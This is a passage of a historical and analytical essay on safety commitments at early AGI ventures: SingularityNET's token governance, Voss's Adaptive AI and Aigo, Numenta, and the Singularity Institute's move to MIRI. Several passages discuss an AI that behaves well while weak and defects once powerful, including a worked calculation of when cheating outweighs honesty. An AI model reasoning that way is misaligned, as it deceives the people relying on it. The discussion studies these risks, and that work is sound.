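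They weighed this against the risk that somebody malicious would copy the code and build something terrible. They were somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of the dangerous knowledge already in libraries, apparently because the people who join such groups can seldom turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how long this would last.

Careless use of public AGI code seems to be a bigger worry than malicious use. Suppose a single closed group has a 10% chance of releasing an unsafe AGI, and open criticism lowers that chance to 1% for each group working from public code. With 20 such groups acting independently, the chance that at least one releases an unsafe AGI is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Openness would be safer with ten groups (9.6%) but not with eleven (10.5%). These figures are invented, and real groups would share bugs and fixes, so their risks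 wouldn't be independent. But the benefit of openness depends on how many people use the code as well as on how carefully they work.

Goertzel and Pitt nearly made this objection themselves. They imagined one team building the AGI Nanny while another raced to launch a self-improving AGI, each with its own version of the OpenCog code. The cautious team could not stop the other from using the code.

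The maxim about bugs also has a limit, because programmers find most bugs when the program misbehaves and somebody looks into it. A flaw in an AGI's goals might produce no visible misbehaviour until the system was powerful, which was Yudkowsky's point about the selfish AI that behaves well while it is weak. People reading the code might catch such a flaw in a goal that somebody had typed in, but they would have more trouble finding one spread across millions of learned connections.

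Openness lets outsiders check a design claim against the code, which nobody could do with Webmind. But it also weakens a promise to pause, because the promise binds only the people who made it, and anyone else may carry on from the last public version. The Institute came to prefer closed development, according to Goertzel and Pitt, and disagreed with its former partner on this point.

### SingularityNET and the token holders

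Goertzel next raised money from the public. In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, an online market in which AI programs would sell services to people and to one another. It raised funds by selling digital tokens, named AGI, recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that no single owner can rewrite it. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) reported that buyers could spend the tokens on AI services and also use them for "democratic governance".

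In his pitch, Goertzel said that a few companies were hiring every AI researcher and buying every AI startup, so human-level AI would eventually come from them. He and Pitt had expressed this distrust of elites in print five years before there was a token to sell, but the idea that token holders would govern the technology arrived with the tokens. He therefore seems to have come to favor openness through argument, while money probably had more to do with the form that "democracy" took.

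In a talk for Big Think, he described SingularityNET as a network of AIs with no central governing agent, under the democratic control of all its participants. But according to a summary in Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, only token holders with a good enough reputation on the network would have their votes counted. The SingularityNET Foundation, the body behind the project, also had to approve every change they voted for, which made it a fairly central agent.

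The second version of SingularityNET's white paper (2019) made it a key goal to ensure that the technology is "benevolent by human standards" and that the network rewards beneficial participants. Cardano Cube's *About SingularityNET* explains that this mattered because the project hoped to play a central part in launching self-improving AGI. The goal was a claim about design that set no standard for benevolence, because it left open which humans would judge. The scheme did set aside some tokens for socially useful "benefit tasks", with voters helping to choose them. Funding such tasks is worthwhile but doesn't prevent anyone from doing harm.

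The same white paper set out a timetable for handing power to token holders. They would vote on minor changes in the first two years and on major ones from the third, with one vote per token. A 51% majority would be enough until the fifth year, when major changes would need 65%.

SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, a long proposal from 2024, is the best evidence of what came of this. Members of an elected Supervisory Council and a Foundation employee were among its main authors, so the criticism comes from inside. Fewer than 100 people had voted in the council's election. The council found that only the Foundation could start a vote, and that it also set the eligibility and voting rules. The Foundation held the keys to the wallets set aside for the community, although the white paper had provided for handing them over. Strategy was "fully centralized" and revolved mainly around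 Goertzel's ideas about AGI.

The council was blunter about safety. It found no ethics or safety oversight of the Foundation's decisions on AGI development, the companies it had spun off or the projects it paid for. A team was drafting a framework for managing risk, but the framework had no practical influence yet. More and more money went to development and infrastructure, and almost none to safety. The council did not think open-source code or a blockchain could substitute for including the people AGI would affect.

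The *Blueprint* suggested an ethics and safety officer who would take part in development decisions, and perhaps a safety council with its own funds that would review all code before release. It also proposed an unusually good test of whether such checks worked: they should have stopped at least one Foundation project on ethical or safety grounds. The *Blueprint* is not binding, and no such case is publicly known.

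Token holders did vote on one large decision in 2024. In March, SingularityNET and two other blockchain companies, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, announced the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance and a plan to merge their tokens. The Foundation had negotiated the merger in private, and holders voted yes or no before they could read the combined body's constitution. The Supervisory Council publicly opposed the Foundation's position and lost.

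In the members' announcement, *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance token merger approved*, Goertzel said the merger brought the members closer to "open, democratic, and decentralized" superintelligence. The vote kept to the 2019 timetable, but the Foundation gave up nothing by holding it, because token holders approved what the Foundation had already arranged. The promise will be tested when they reject something the Foundation wants.

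The 65% rule gives token holders some power to refuse, since a little over 35% of the tokens voted is enough to block a proposal. But they cannot propose a safer alternative. Because each token carries one vote, people who can afford more tokens have more influence, and somebody who bought tokens hoping for a higher price has a reason to dislike delays.

### What the alliance promises now

The three foundations remained separate legal entities with their own leaders, but the ASI Alliance reported after the merger began in July 2024 that they had converted their treasuries into the shared token. The value of the funds behind Goertzel's research therefore depended on a token price that his partners also influenced. Each foundation was to send two representatives to a joint council. Large decisions, such as admitting a new member, would need approval from both the council and token holders.

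Ocean Protocol, a founding member, left the alliance in October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean had withdrawn its directors and resigned with immediate effect. According to Forkast, Ocean said Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens belonging to an independent body. Ocean also called the alliance slow and more interested in show than in products. The other two members disputed this. In ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the remaining directors said they were taking legal advice. The dispute was over tokens, although the members evidently had obligations to each other that the directors thought warranted legal advice.

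A month later the alliance released early versions of two pieces of software. One was OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, redesigned from the ground up by Goertzel's team. It stores knowledge in a network called Atomspace, a descendant of Novamente's nodes and links, and its programs are written in a language called MeTTa. The other was ASI:Chain, a blockchain meant to run MeTTa programs. The alliance invited developers to build "safer, more transparent applications" with them. In the launch report by Robotics and Automation News, the selling point was that "no single company holds the keys".

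A DL News interview gave a more specific account of the safety features. MeTTa programs would pass through a form designed to make their behaviour unambiguous, so people could verify what the code would do before it ran. Time locks would delay changes to the blockchain to give others a chance to object. Token holders would choose the operators who keep the ledger.

The first of these is a real design claim, and oddly close to an approach that Goertzel had criticised. Verification can show that a program has a property only if somebody can state the property exactly. That is possible for "this program never spends from that wallet" but not for "this program is benevolent by human standards", for the reason he and Pitt gave in 2012 when they argued against provably Friendly AI. A learning system also acts on what it has learned, so checking the original code leaves much of its later behaviour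 unverified. The feature should still prevent many ordinary accidents.

The time locks could become the closest Goertzel has come to a binding rule, because the software would enforce them even against its makers. They would protect the blockchain but would not restrain a copy of Hyperon running on someone's own computers, and anyone can copy Hyperon. In November 2025 the chain was still a network for developers, with a test network and then a public one to follow.

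Token holders already vote on proposals to Deep Funding, a programme that the ASI Alliance says pays developers for AI services, research and tools as they reach agreed milestones. They can also accept or reject large changes that the leadership proposes. But no published rule lets them order the Hyperon team to pause, or requires the team to show that a system is safe before making it more capable.

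In January 2026, Goertzel debated the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on whether increasingly autonomous AI deserves moral standing or must always remain under human control, according to IT Brief UK's *SingularityNET stories*. If Hyperon ever makes this a practical question, its developers and the Foundation that pays them will decide, unless the rules change first.

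## Adaptive AI and Numenta: general intelligence turned into products

Goertzel rewrote his safety claims several times as his funders changed, but Peter Voss held roughly the same view for two decades, while his research turned into call-centre software. He thought that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before he co-founded Numenta in 2005, was just as calm about AGI, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thought an intelligent machine would have no desires unless somebody gave it some.

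A founder who believes either of these things has little reason to make promises about safety, and neither company is known to have made any.

### Voss was more worried in 1996

Five years before he started Adaptive AI, Voss discussed AI online with David Musick, who expected advanced machines to escape human control and leave current forms of life little chance. Musick didn't mind, and called it survival of the fittest. Voss (1996) answered in *Controlling AI*, "I'll die trying!" He wanted to see AI happen, but only because it might expand his own life and those of people dear to him.

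He thought major breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology were crucial before AI completely outsmarted people. If people understood how they arrived at their own values, they would have a chance of developing an AI that shared their purposes. He also suggested developing AI first as an extension of human minds, so that people would gain knowledge and creativity before the machines became too autonomous. Both plans required designers who knew what they were doing, and he did not want to leave the design to random or evolutionary processes.

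This is close to the reasoning behind Friendly AI, and Adaptive AI later followed part of it. In his 2002 paper, Voss chose to engineer the system explicitly instead of evolving it, but he gave engineering reasons and did not present the choice as a safety measure. Engineered programs come with documentation and are easier to debug. He also considered evolution an extremely inefficient way to design anything, so the company sacrificed nothing by rejecting it.

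Voss also spent a good deal of time studying whether one could build a moral system on rationality, and the work left him much less worried about AI.

### Why a cleverer machine might be a better one

Voss explained his new view on 10 December 2005, in a lecture to a colloquium on the law of transhuman persons. In the published version (Voss, 2006), he wrote that an AGI would "inherently have many of the moral virtues that rationality brings with it". He regarded honesty and integrity as by-products of rationality. He thought an AGI would foresee the consequences of its actions better than people do, and would lack the evolved survival instincts that often keep people from behaving well. He did not expect it to want life or power for itself.

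Voss even thought an AGI with a mind of its own would be less frightening than one without. He reasoned that a machine that is purely a tool is only as moral as its user, whereas an independent mind might well be benign. He worried more about AGI in the wrong hands, but he also expected AGI to improve people. It could whisper in your ear and ask whether losing your temper was really smart. Voss believed people would come to rely on this advice until they could no longer tell the AGI's decisions from their own, and that they would be better for it. The journalist Bailey heard Voss make the same proposal at the 2007 Singularity Summit and wondered, in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), whether he could really ignore the suggestions of an assistant that clever.

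Some of this came from Ayn Rand, the novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, bases morality on rational self-interest. Voss said in an interview that Rand had helped him crystallise his business ethics and inspired crucial aspects of his theory of intelligence. Part of the interview appears in a discussion on the blog of Carrico (2007), a critic of transhumanism.

Voss had little room in a lecture to defend the argument, and it can be made stronger than he made it. Much human wrongdoing comes from temper, short-sightedness and mistakes about the facts, and a machine that reasoned better would avoid a lot of it. It would also see that honesty usually pays. Suppose that honest dealing with people is worth 3 units a month to a machine, while cheating them brings in 10 units at once and nothing afterwards, because nobody will deal with it again. If the machine values a unit next month at a fraction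 *d* of a unit now, honesty is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

which is more than 10 whenever *d* is above 0.7. So a patient machine would be honest even if it cared about nobody.

But the reward for cheating grows with the machine's power. If it could seize 1,000 units, *d* would have to be above 0.997. If it could take everything people have and never need them again, it might have no reason to be honest, however patient it was. Yudkowsky had made the same point to Goertzel with his story of the selfish AI.

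The argument then has to rest on something more ambitious than self-interest. Perhaps a good enough reasoner would discover that cruelty is wrong and therefore not want to be cruel. Moral internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement motivates whoever makes it. If that is true, and reason can find moral truths as it finds mathematical ones, then intelligence and goodness should tend to rise together.

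The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine can be very good at reaching goals without sharing ours. The same skills serve any goal, so a program that can work out which dose will cure a patient can also work out which will kill him. A short statement of the thesis on Econlib includes a flat denial of moral internalism, along with the claim that AIs are not "automatically nice".

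*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* gives a longer defence. It first notes that the morals of scientists and mathematicians, the stereotypical intelligent people, have varied widely. It then argues that if people can build human-level AIs at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence people could build directly or indirectly. A machine's high intelligence is therefore no reason to presume that it is moral, and somebody has to find out what its goals are.

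This reply seems decisive to an engineer, but it does not show that clever machines will be bad, and philosophers still disagree about moral internalism. If a company relied on Voss's argument, its safety would depend on one side of that dispute being right. Voss also conceded that the builder matters. He thought AGI would not be harmful to people "unless it is specifically designed to be," and that it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first one. If the builder's purpose shapes the machine's character, rationality is not enough to make it good.

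Rand's ethics is not much help to Voss here. She held that only living things can have values, because only they can die, and she illustrated this with an indestructible robot to which nothing could matter. Voss's AGI could presumably be destroyed, but it would not mind, so it would lack the self-interest from which Rand derived honesty. Programmers could make it care about human interests instead, but they would first have to work out what those interests are, which is the task Voss had considered urgent in 1996.

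### What Adaptive AI itself published

Those were Voss's personal opinions, and the company published much less. When Voss announced the company in December 2001, his notice did not mention safety. He sent it to SL4, among other places, and Daniel Ust, who worked in software quality assurance, replied within two hours to ask for a programming job.

Voss knew what the Singularity Institute wanted from companies like his, since he had written a commentary on its Guidelines. *About Peter Voss* lists the essay, whose title puts "Friendly" in quotation marks.

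The silence is harder to excuse in the 2002 paper, because Voss was describing a seed AI that would eventually redesign itself. Its goals could be hard-wired, supplied from outside or generated by the system. Voss did not say what the hard-wired goals should be, or how programmers would correct them once the system was able to judge the corrections for itself. Yudkowsky had designed external reference semantics for this problem, and he thought a company could have added it in 2001.

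A few features of the design might have helped a cautious overseer. The system could in principle retrace its reasoning step by step, and programmers could label the nodes and links in its memory. Voss listed these among the advantages of an engineered mind over a copied brain. He mentioned fear of AGI only as one reason so few researchers were working on it. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, helped write the paper's section on rival projects, which compared their designs but did not discuss their safety.

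The company was very small. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) sought one or two more people in Los Angeles and offered them mainly "equity and satisfaction", with a little cash. The company could not have paid for a safety adviser, but it could have written a paragraph about its intentions.

No such paragraph by Adaptive AI has been found, only forecasts by its founder, Voss. His remark about the military could have become a promise about his company's conduct if he had added that it would refuse military work, but he is not known to have done so.

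Voss also gave dates for his forecasts. In the 2005 lecture he expected AGI in three to six years, which meant 2011 at the latest. In September 2007 he told the Singularity Summit that it would come almost certainly within ten years and quite likely within five. A commenter on Carrico's blog complained that year that Voss and Goertzel had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". The ten years ran out in 2017, the year Adaptive AI came to an end.

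Voss used these dates to dismiss regulation. He told the colloquium that governments might try to outlaw AGI in private hands but would not have time, and that events would overtake the legal questions. Legislators had far more time than he predicted.

### The engine answers the telephone

The first big product to come out of Voss's AI research was an automated service for call centres. He sold it through a separate firm, SmartAction, which started in a small apartment near Los Angeles. The biographical note in *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) dates the firm to 2008, while Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth's SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* gives 2009.

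According to Danaylov's note, SmartAction used an AGI engine to run its calls, whereas Webmind sold a text classifier that did not contain the company's engine. But a telephone agent has little opportunity to misbehave. If it never deceives a caller about a delivery, that may be because nothing in its work rewards deception, and its good behaviour would not show what a far more capable version would do.

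In an April 2014 interview titled "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!", Voss talked with Danaylov about Friendly AI and what Danaylov called Voss's "[revised] optimism" about when AGI would arrive. In a second conversation a month later, Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, they discussed whether and how higher intelligence can make us moral. Voss had evidently changed his timetable but still believed AGI would be beneficial.

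On 10 July 2024 Capacity, a St. Louis company that automates customer support, announced that it had bought SmartAction and CereProc, a Scottish maker of synthetic voices. The press release, *AI-Powered Support Automation Platform Acquires CereProc and SmartAction* (2024), covers voice agents, contact centres and Capacity's growth of more than 80% in annual recurring revenue. It does not mention Voss, AGI or AGI safety. Dallas Innovates named Voss as SmartAction's founder but did not mention AGI either.

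The terms of the sale are confidential, but they seem unlikely to restrict how Capacity may use the technology, since a buyer of call-centre software would see no reason for such a condition. SmartAction had no known public commitment on AGI safety for the sale to carry over or cancel.

Voss was by then running Aigo. In an interview with InTechnology, online by May 2024, he described a company with two divisions. One works on AGI, using a system that has vision and learns by interacting with a virtual world. The other sells a text-only "chatbot with a brain" to large call centres, including those of the 1-800-Flowers group. This looks like a larger version of the separate tracks he had planned in 2002 to stop commerce from taking over the research. An undated biography from the Atlas Society, an Objectivist organisation, credits Aigo with replacing thousands of call-centre agents and says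 it is now "gearing up to reach human-level intelligence".

Aigo's clearest design claim is about privacy. It stores what it learns about each customer in a separate profile, so a client can delete one person's history without touching anyone else's. Voss contrasted this with statistical models that mix everybody's information. A client could check this claim in an afternoon, unlike a claim about the morals of a future AGI, which no one could check. Voss let each client decide how to use the data.

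When InTechnology's host asked about the biggest threats as AGI approached, Voss replied that many problems with early AI come from it not being intelligent enough. He thought more intelligence would make it safer, and said he was not that concerned about direct risk from AI. He was more concerned about how people would cope with not having to work, since lottery winners often cope badly. In this answer, he did not mention people misusing AGI, which he had called a much bigger concern in 2005.

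He wanted everybody in the world to have a personal assistant that ran on something like a smartphone and served its owner instead of "some mega corporation". This in effect turned his 1996 plan to develop AI as an extension of our own minds into a product. But the original plan was meant to keep people ahead of AI while they worked out their values, and the later version doesn't include that aim.

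The case for universal access also depends heavily on the argument that intelligence improves people. In 2005 Voss asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. If they are, giving one to everyone means giving one to the worst people too. He was still discussing the ethical implications of developing AGI in the AI and the Future of Work interview *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai, On Making AI Smarter*. Neither interview is known to have led Aigo to commit to any specific action before its AGI division succeeds.

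### Hawkins and the machine without desires

Hawkins argued in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, works by constantly predicting what it will sense next. He thought engineers could build machines on the same principle. Fear, greed and ambition, he argued, depend on older parts of the brain, which engineers could leave out.

He developed the argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). In this theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of similar columns. Each learns its own models of objects, and the columns vote on what the brain is sensing. Together they produce a model of the world, which Hawkins compared to a map. A general can use a map to surround an army, and a trader can use the same map to sell goods. The map has no goals of its own, so they have to come from whoever or whatever uses it.

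He had put this more bluntly to a conference audience in 2014. According to an EE Times report reproduced in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), he said artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is. He also expected to finish reverse-engineering the neocortex in less than five years. The distinction between intelligence and self-replication fits a virus, which has no intelligence and kills by making so many copies of itself. It is less reassuring for software, because a computer can copy a program very easily.

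Hawkins also doubted that there would be a hard takeoff, because a machine has to learn about the world by interacting with it, and that takes time however fast it thinks. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, Bailey reported, Yudkowsky had imagined a mind a million times faster than a human brain, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If a research project takes people a year and half of that is waiting for experiments, the fast mind would still need six months. If only 1% of the year is waiting, it would finish in under four days.

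Hawkins's objection is a good reason to expect delays in fields where cells have to grow or instruments have to be built, but a weaker reason to expect slow self-improvement, because much of the work of redesigning an AI is writing and testing programs.

The writer Sam Harris put the opposing case to Hawkins on his podcast in July 2021. The notes for the episode, *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), list the alignment problem and "bad outcomes vs existential risk" among its subjects. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris "pounded away" with the argument that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was going on inside them. Hawkins still saw no existential risk.

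Hawkins did worry about catastrophe, but he expected people to cause it. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* describes his proposal to preserve human knowledge on Earth, in orbit or in deep space in case our civilisation destroys itself.

A more damaging objection came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who discussed his review of the 2021 book on Numenta's own forum under the title *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. Byrnes argued that motivation is in general an unsolved problem, and explained how a badly motivated robot could do harm. His point weakens the comparison with a map, because customers will want machines that act. Somebody will have to add goals, and the safety of the whole machine will then depend on the part that Hawkins's theory leaves out.

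One forum member told Byrnes to study the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that learn from signals of reward and punishment. He wrote that these signals are the true source of motivation. This may be good neuroscience, but the engineer still has to decide which signals to send, a problem Goertzel also had with his "baby" Webmind. Another member objected to the assumption that intelligence can be amoral. Voss could have made the same objection, but it conflicts with Hawkins's view of intelligence as a map, which has no morals.

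Hawkins agreed with his critics on the main theoretical point, that intelligence and goals are separate, which is roughly the orthogonality thesis. He found this reassuring because engineers get to choose the goals, while Byrnes worried that they do not yet know how to choose them well. Voss disagreed with both because he expected good values to come with rationality.

### What a change of product does to a promise

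Numenta's products were even further from AGI than a telephone agent. One of them, Grok, monitored servers for signs of trouble. It used the company's hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), which learns the normal sequence of readings and raises an alarm when a reading differs too much from its prediction. Later the company sold software for running language models more efficiently on ordinary processors.

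Hawkins's forecast about brain-like AGI and Voss's forecast about rational machines are both untested, because neither could be tested on a server monitor or SmartAction's phone agents. The dates they gave have passed, however, with Hawkins's five years ending in 2019.

Neither company had made a safety promise that its change of product could affect. Suppose, though, that Adaptive AI had promised in 2002 to let outsiders inspect its system before the system redesigned itself. Selling phone agents would have neither kept nor broken that promise, because the system never reached the point of redesigning itself. If the company had instead promised an inspection before every commercial release, it would have had to keep or break that promise by the time SmartAction served its first customer.

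The wording of the condition that triggers a safety promise therefore matters more than how strongly the promise is worded. A firm that had adopted Yudkowsky's 2001 rules and then moved into call centres might never have had to act on the later rules. Such a move wouldn't imply that the firm was trying to escape its obligations. Adaptive AI paid its staff mostly in shares, and the need for customers' money is enough to explain the change of product.

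A promise of this sort can lapse without ever being tested. Aigo kept an AGI division alongside its chatbots, so a promise about self-modification would still have been relevant to its work. The promise would have lapsed if the company had quietly dropped it while that research continued, even though no machine had come near the threshold. Dropping it would have made no practical difference if Aigo had given up AGI altogether.

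The research does not always stay with the product. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) included Hawkins's method, HTM, among 72 active AGI projects, but Aigo does not appear in its overview. In 2024 Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project, with support from the Gates Foundation, to build machines based on the theory in Hawkins's book. The project has since become a separate nonprofit. Its first system, Monty, learns the shapes of objects by moving sensors over them. The code is open source, so the people who eventually give such a system its goals may have no connection with Hawkins or Numenta.

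## The Singularity Institute: a builder that stopped building

Voss and Hawkins drifted away from AGI because customers wanted something else. The Singularity Institute, which had no customers, gave up its plan to build an AGI as its founders grew more worried about safety. In 26 years it has not produced an AGI system or a serious prototype.

### Speed first

In January 2000, six months before he co-founded the Institute, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a seed AI to arrive first, by 2010 or preferably 2005. Once it was intelligent enough, the AI would "decide what to do next". He wanted supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, and he thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China. Ideally, the companies renting out the supercomputers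 would share his beliefs or "turn a blind eye" when it was time to run the final program.

This haste depended on the assumption, which Voss later shared, that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in its 2024 strategy update that this was why the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. By his account, Yudkowsky came to see that the assumption was completely wrong, and the Institute turned to safety around 2003.

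The early documents suggest that the founders were thinking about safety in their first few months but did not expect it to delay them. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In November 2000 Spike Jones, an admirer of the project, asked whether there would be an off switch. Atkins replied that none was planned at the time. He said the Institute would make progress on safety "as we go" and would reduce all possible risks before it turned the machine on. He was reassured that the builders would have "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations, but controlling how a system starts doesn't help much if nobody can predict what it will become.

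### Yudkowsky's account of 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the moment he decided that the institute had to stop building AI: "I knew I had to stop." In late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. He had since accepted that Friendly AI needed work, but he had never really believed that he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

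Yudkowsky was most critical of an argument he had once used himself, that a project which delays for safety will lose to one that doesn't care about safety at all. He now thought this meant judging AI projects against each other instead of by whether they were likely to be safe. If the most careful of ten teams has a 5% chance of building a safe AI and the others have a 1% chance, the careful team is the best, but it still kills everyone 19 times out of 20. He concluded that he should not proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

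This rule is hard to fault if stopping leaves the world as it was. But if one of the other nine teams is certain to go ahead, 5% is better than 1%, and the careful team has a reason to hurry. Yudkowsky's main answer was that he suspected people who used this argument could easily imagine a rival winning, but could not really imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. That may well be true of many of them, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

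Stopping also meant losing status, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. AGI researchers respected people who had code, or at least a startup that would write some once it had funding, and anyone who admitted to not being ready immediately lost their respect. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had never had a program ready to run, but this didn't comfort him, because he had fully intended to write one.

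### What he and the Institute wrote at the time

Yudkowsky wrote the essay six years after the event. His messages from the period support his claim that he changed his mind, but suggest that it took longer than the essay describes.

One reader of the essay found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year on it. But he was concentrating on AI because he thought humanity was too inattentive to support such projects, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that computers kept getting more powerful. So at the end of 2002 he still felt he was in a race.

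By the following spring Yudkowsky sounded much more like the 2008 essay. On 10 May 2003 he told Hibbard that he found it alarming not to have a full specification for Friendly AI. He said a working theory would have to describe morality entirely in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knew how to perform. He also thought that a young Friendly AI should not meddle in the real world at all. On 29 May he wrote that elected politicians lacked the humility "in the face of Nature" to survive the Singularity. The 2008 essay likewise presents Nature as an indifferent examiner. The Institute also cancelled Flare in 2003, a programming language for AI that it had begun developing in 2001.

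The Institute still planned to build an AGI, though. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, new executive director Tyler Emerson announced an "upcoming software development project" to produce the world's first AGI (Emerson, 2004). Emerson reported that the design was nearly complete but that the theory of Friendliness needed much more work. The Institute had confirmed two members of its development team, including Yudkowsky, and was looking for more. Its list of common questions still explained how best to "accelerate the singularity".

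Emerson was trying to attract donors and programmers, so he had reason to make the project sound close. Even so, "stop" evidently meant that Yudkowsky would put off writing the program until he had the theory. The Institute continued to think of itself mainly as a future builder for another decade or so.

The same bulletin contains the firmest safety commitment known from any of the ventures described so far. The Institute's policy was to "not initiate a project with a major potential for existential risk" until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. This was a conduct promise, made in the organisation's own name, but the Institute would decide which projects were dangerous and what counted as proof. In 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog without any such proof. That was consistent with the policy only if OpenCog had no real chance of becoming dangerous, and Yudkowsky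 believed it had none.

### From building to mathematics, and then to a halt

The Institute's official aims changed as follows. Timelines Wiki took the first four from tax forms, and the last is from MIRI's strategy update.

| Date | Stated aim | Place of building an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI | The whole purpose |
| 2007 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying AGI | Still the main purpose |
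| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI, and foster a research community | Part of a wider effort to help humanity survive new technology |
| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact | Last of four activities, to be done "as necessary" |
| 2024 | Get governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI | None |

From about 2006 to 2012 the Institute mostly built a community through the website LessWrong and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It sold the conference in December 2012 and took its present name on 30 January 2013. That April, Muehlhauser (2013) reported in *Greetings from The Executive Director* a party to celebrate the Institute's relaunch "as a mathematics research institute". At the time, the Institute was holding a workshop with Yudkowsky and 11 visiting researchers. Much of its later research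 dealt with idealised reasoners, including how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove.

In 2017 MIRI moved to research that involved more engineering, and the next year it decided to keep new results private by default, in case they helped someone build a dangerous AI. This was a sacrifice, because a research institute depends on publications for its reputation, and it made the work harder for outsiders to judge. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the research push had "largely failed".

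Soares and Yudkowsky spent the next two years looking for a better plan but didn't find one. Then ChatGPT came out, and politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In the 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI in time to prevent human extinction. He now saw more hope in an international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called for governments to "hit the brakes on frontier AI development for a very long time". In its communications strategy, published that May, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down such development worldwide.

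MIRI had reversed the Institute's early stance on government control of AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky had been ready to move the project abroad to escape regulation, and in 2003 he rejected Hibbard's proposal for an agency to monitor AI. Atkins had not planned an off switch for the Institute's own machine. MIRI now wanted a treaty "with actual teeth". If governments would not agree to an immediate halt, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

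But Yudkowsky's old doubt that officials could judge whether a design was safe still applied. A ban on large training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model, mostly avoids this problem because inspectors would only have to find the computers. Regulators would still have to judge safety before lifting the ban, and MIRI conceded that they might struggle to recognise when it was safe to go on. Soares suggested enhancing human intelligence instead, as Yudkowsky had wished in December 2002 that somebody would.

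Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, added a note to the update dissenting from the new priorities. She thought that research was what MIRI did best, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The shift went ahead, and a member of the communications team, writing for MIRI (2024), described the remaining research on how to make AI safe as "much less than before".

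### Donors without customers

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had expected most of the money to come from a few rich people, but at first the Institute raised very little. The gifts Emerson listed for March and April 2004 total roughly $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. The Institute was also trying to raise up to $20,000 to pay Yudkowsky what it called a subsistence salary. This was enough to support one theorist but not a team of programmers. The Institute had no customers or investors, so it could postpone its AGI indefinitely without breaking a contract.

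Jaan Tallinn, one of the creators of Skype, became an important donor. In the winter of 2010–11 he and Evans offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts. On 10 May 2011 he discussed the Institute by telephone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript, which shows what Tallinn thought his donations were paying for.

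Karnofsky argued that if the Institute understood AGI better than others did, it should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as software for translation or speech recognition. This would bring in money and prestige, and give the Institute a way to hold itself accountable. Tallinn disagreed. He thought the chance of people dying in an AGI disaster was at least 10%, and he compared the Institute to someone searching for the cure to a terminal disease, who wouldn't be expected to find a commercial use for it as well.

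A rough calculation shows why sales seemed unimportant to him. If seven billion people faced a 10% risk of extinction, a project that lowered the risk from 10% to 9.99% would save 700,000 lives on average. But this assumes that the project helps. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei replied that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. If the Institute were as likely to raise the risk by that amount as to lower it, the expected benefit would be zero.

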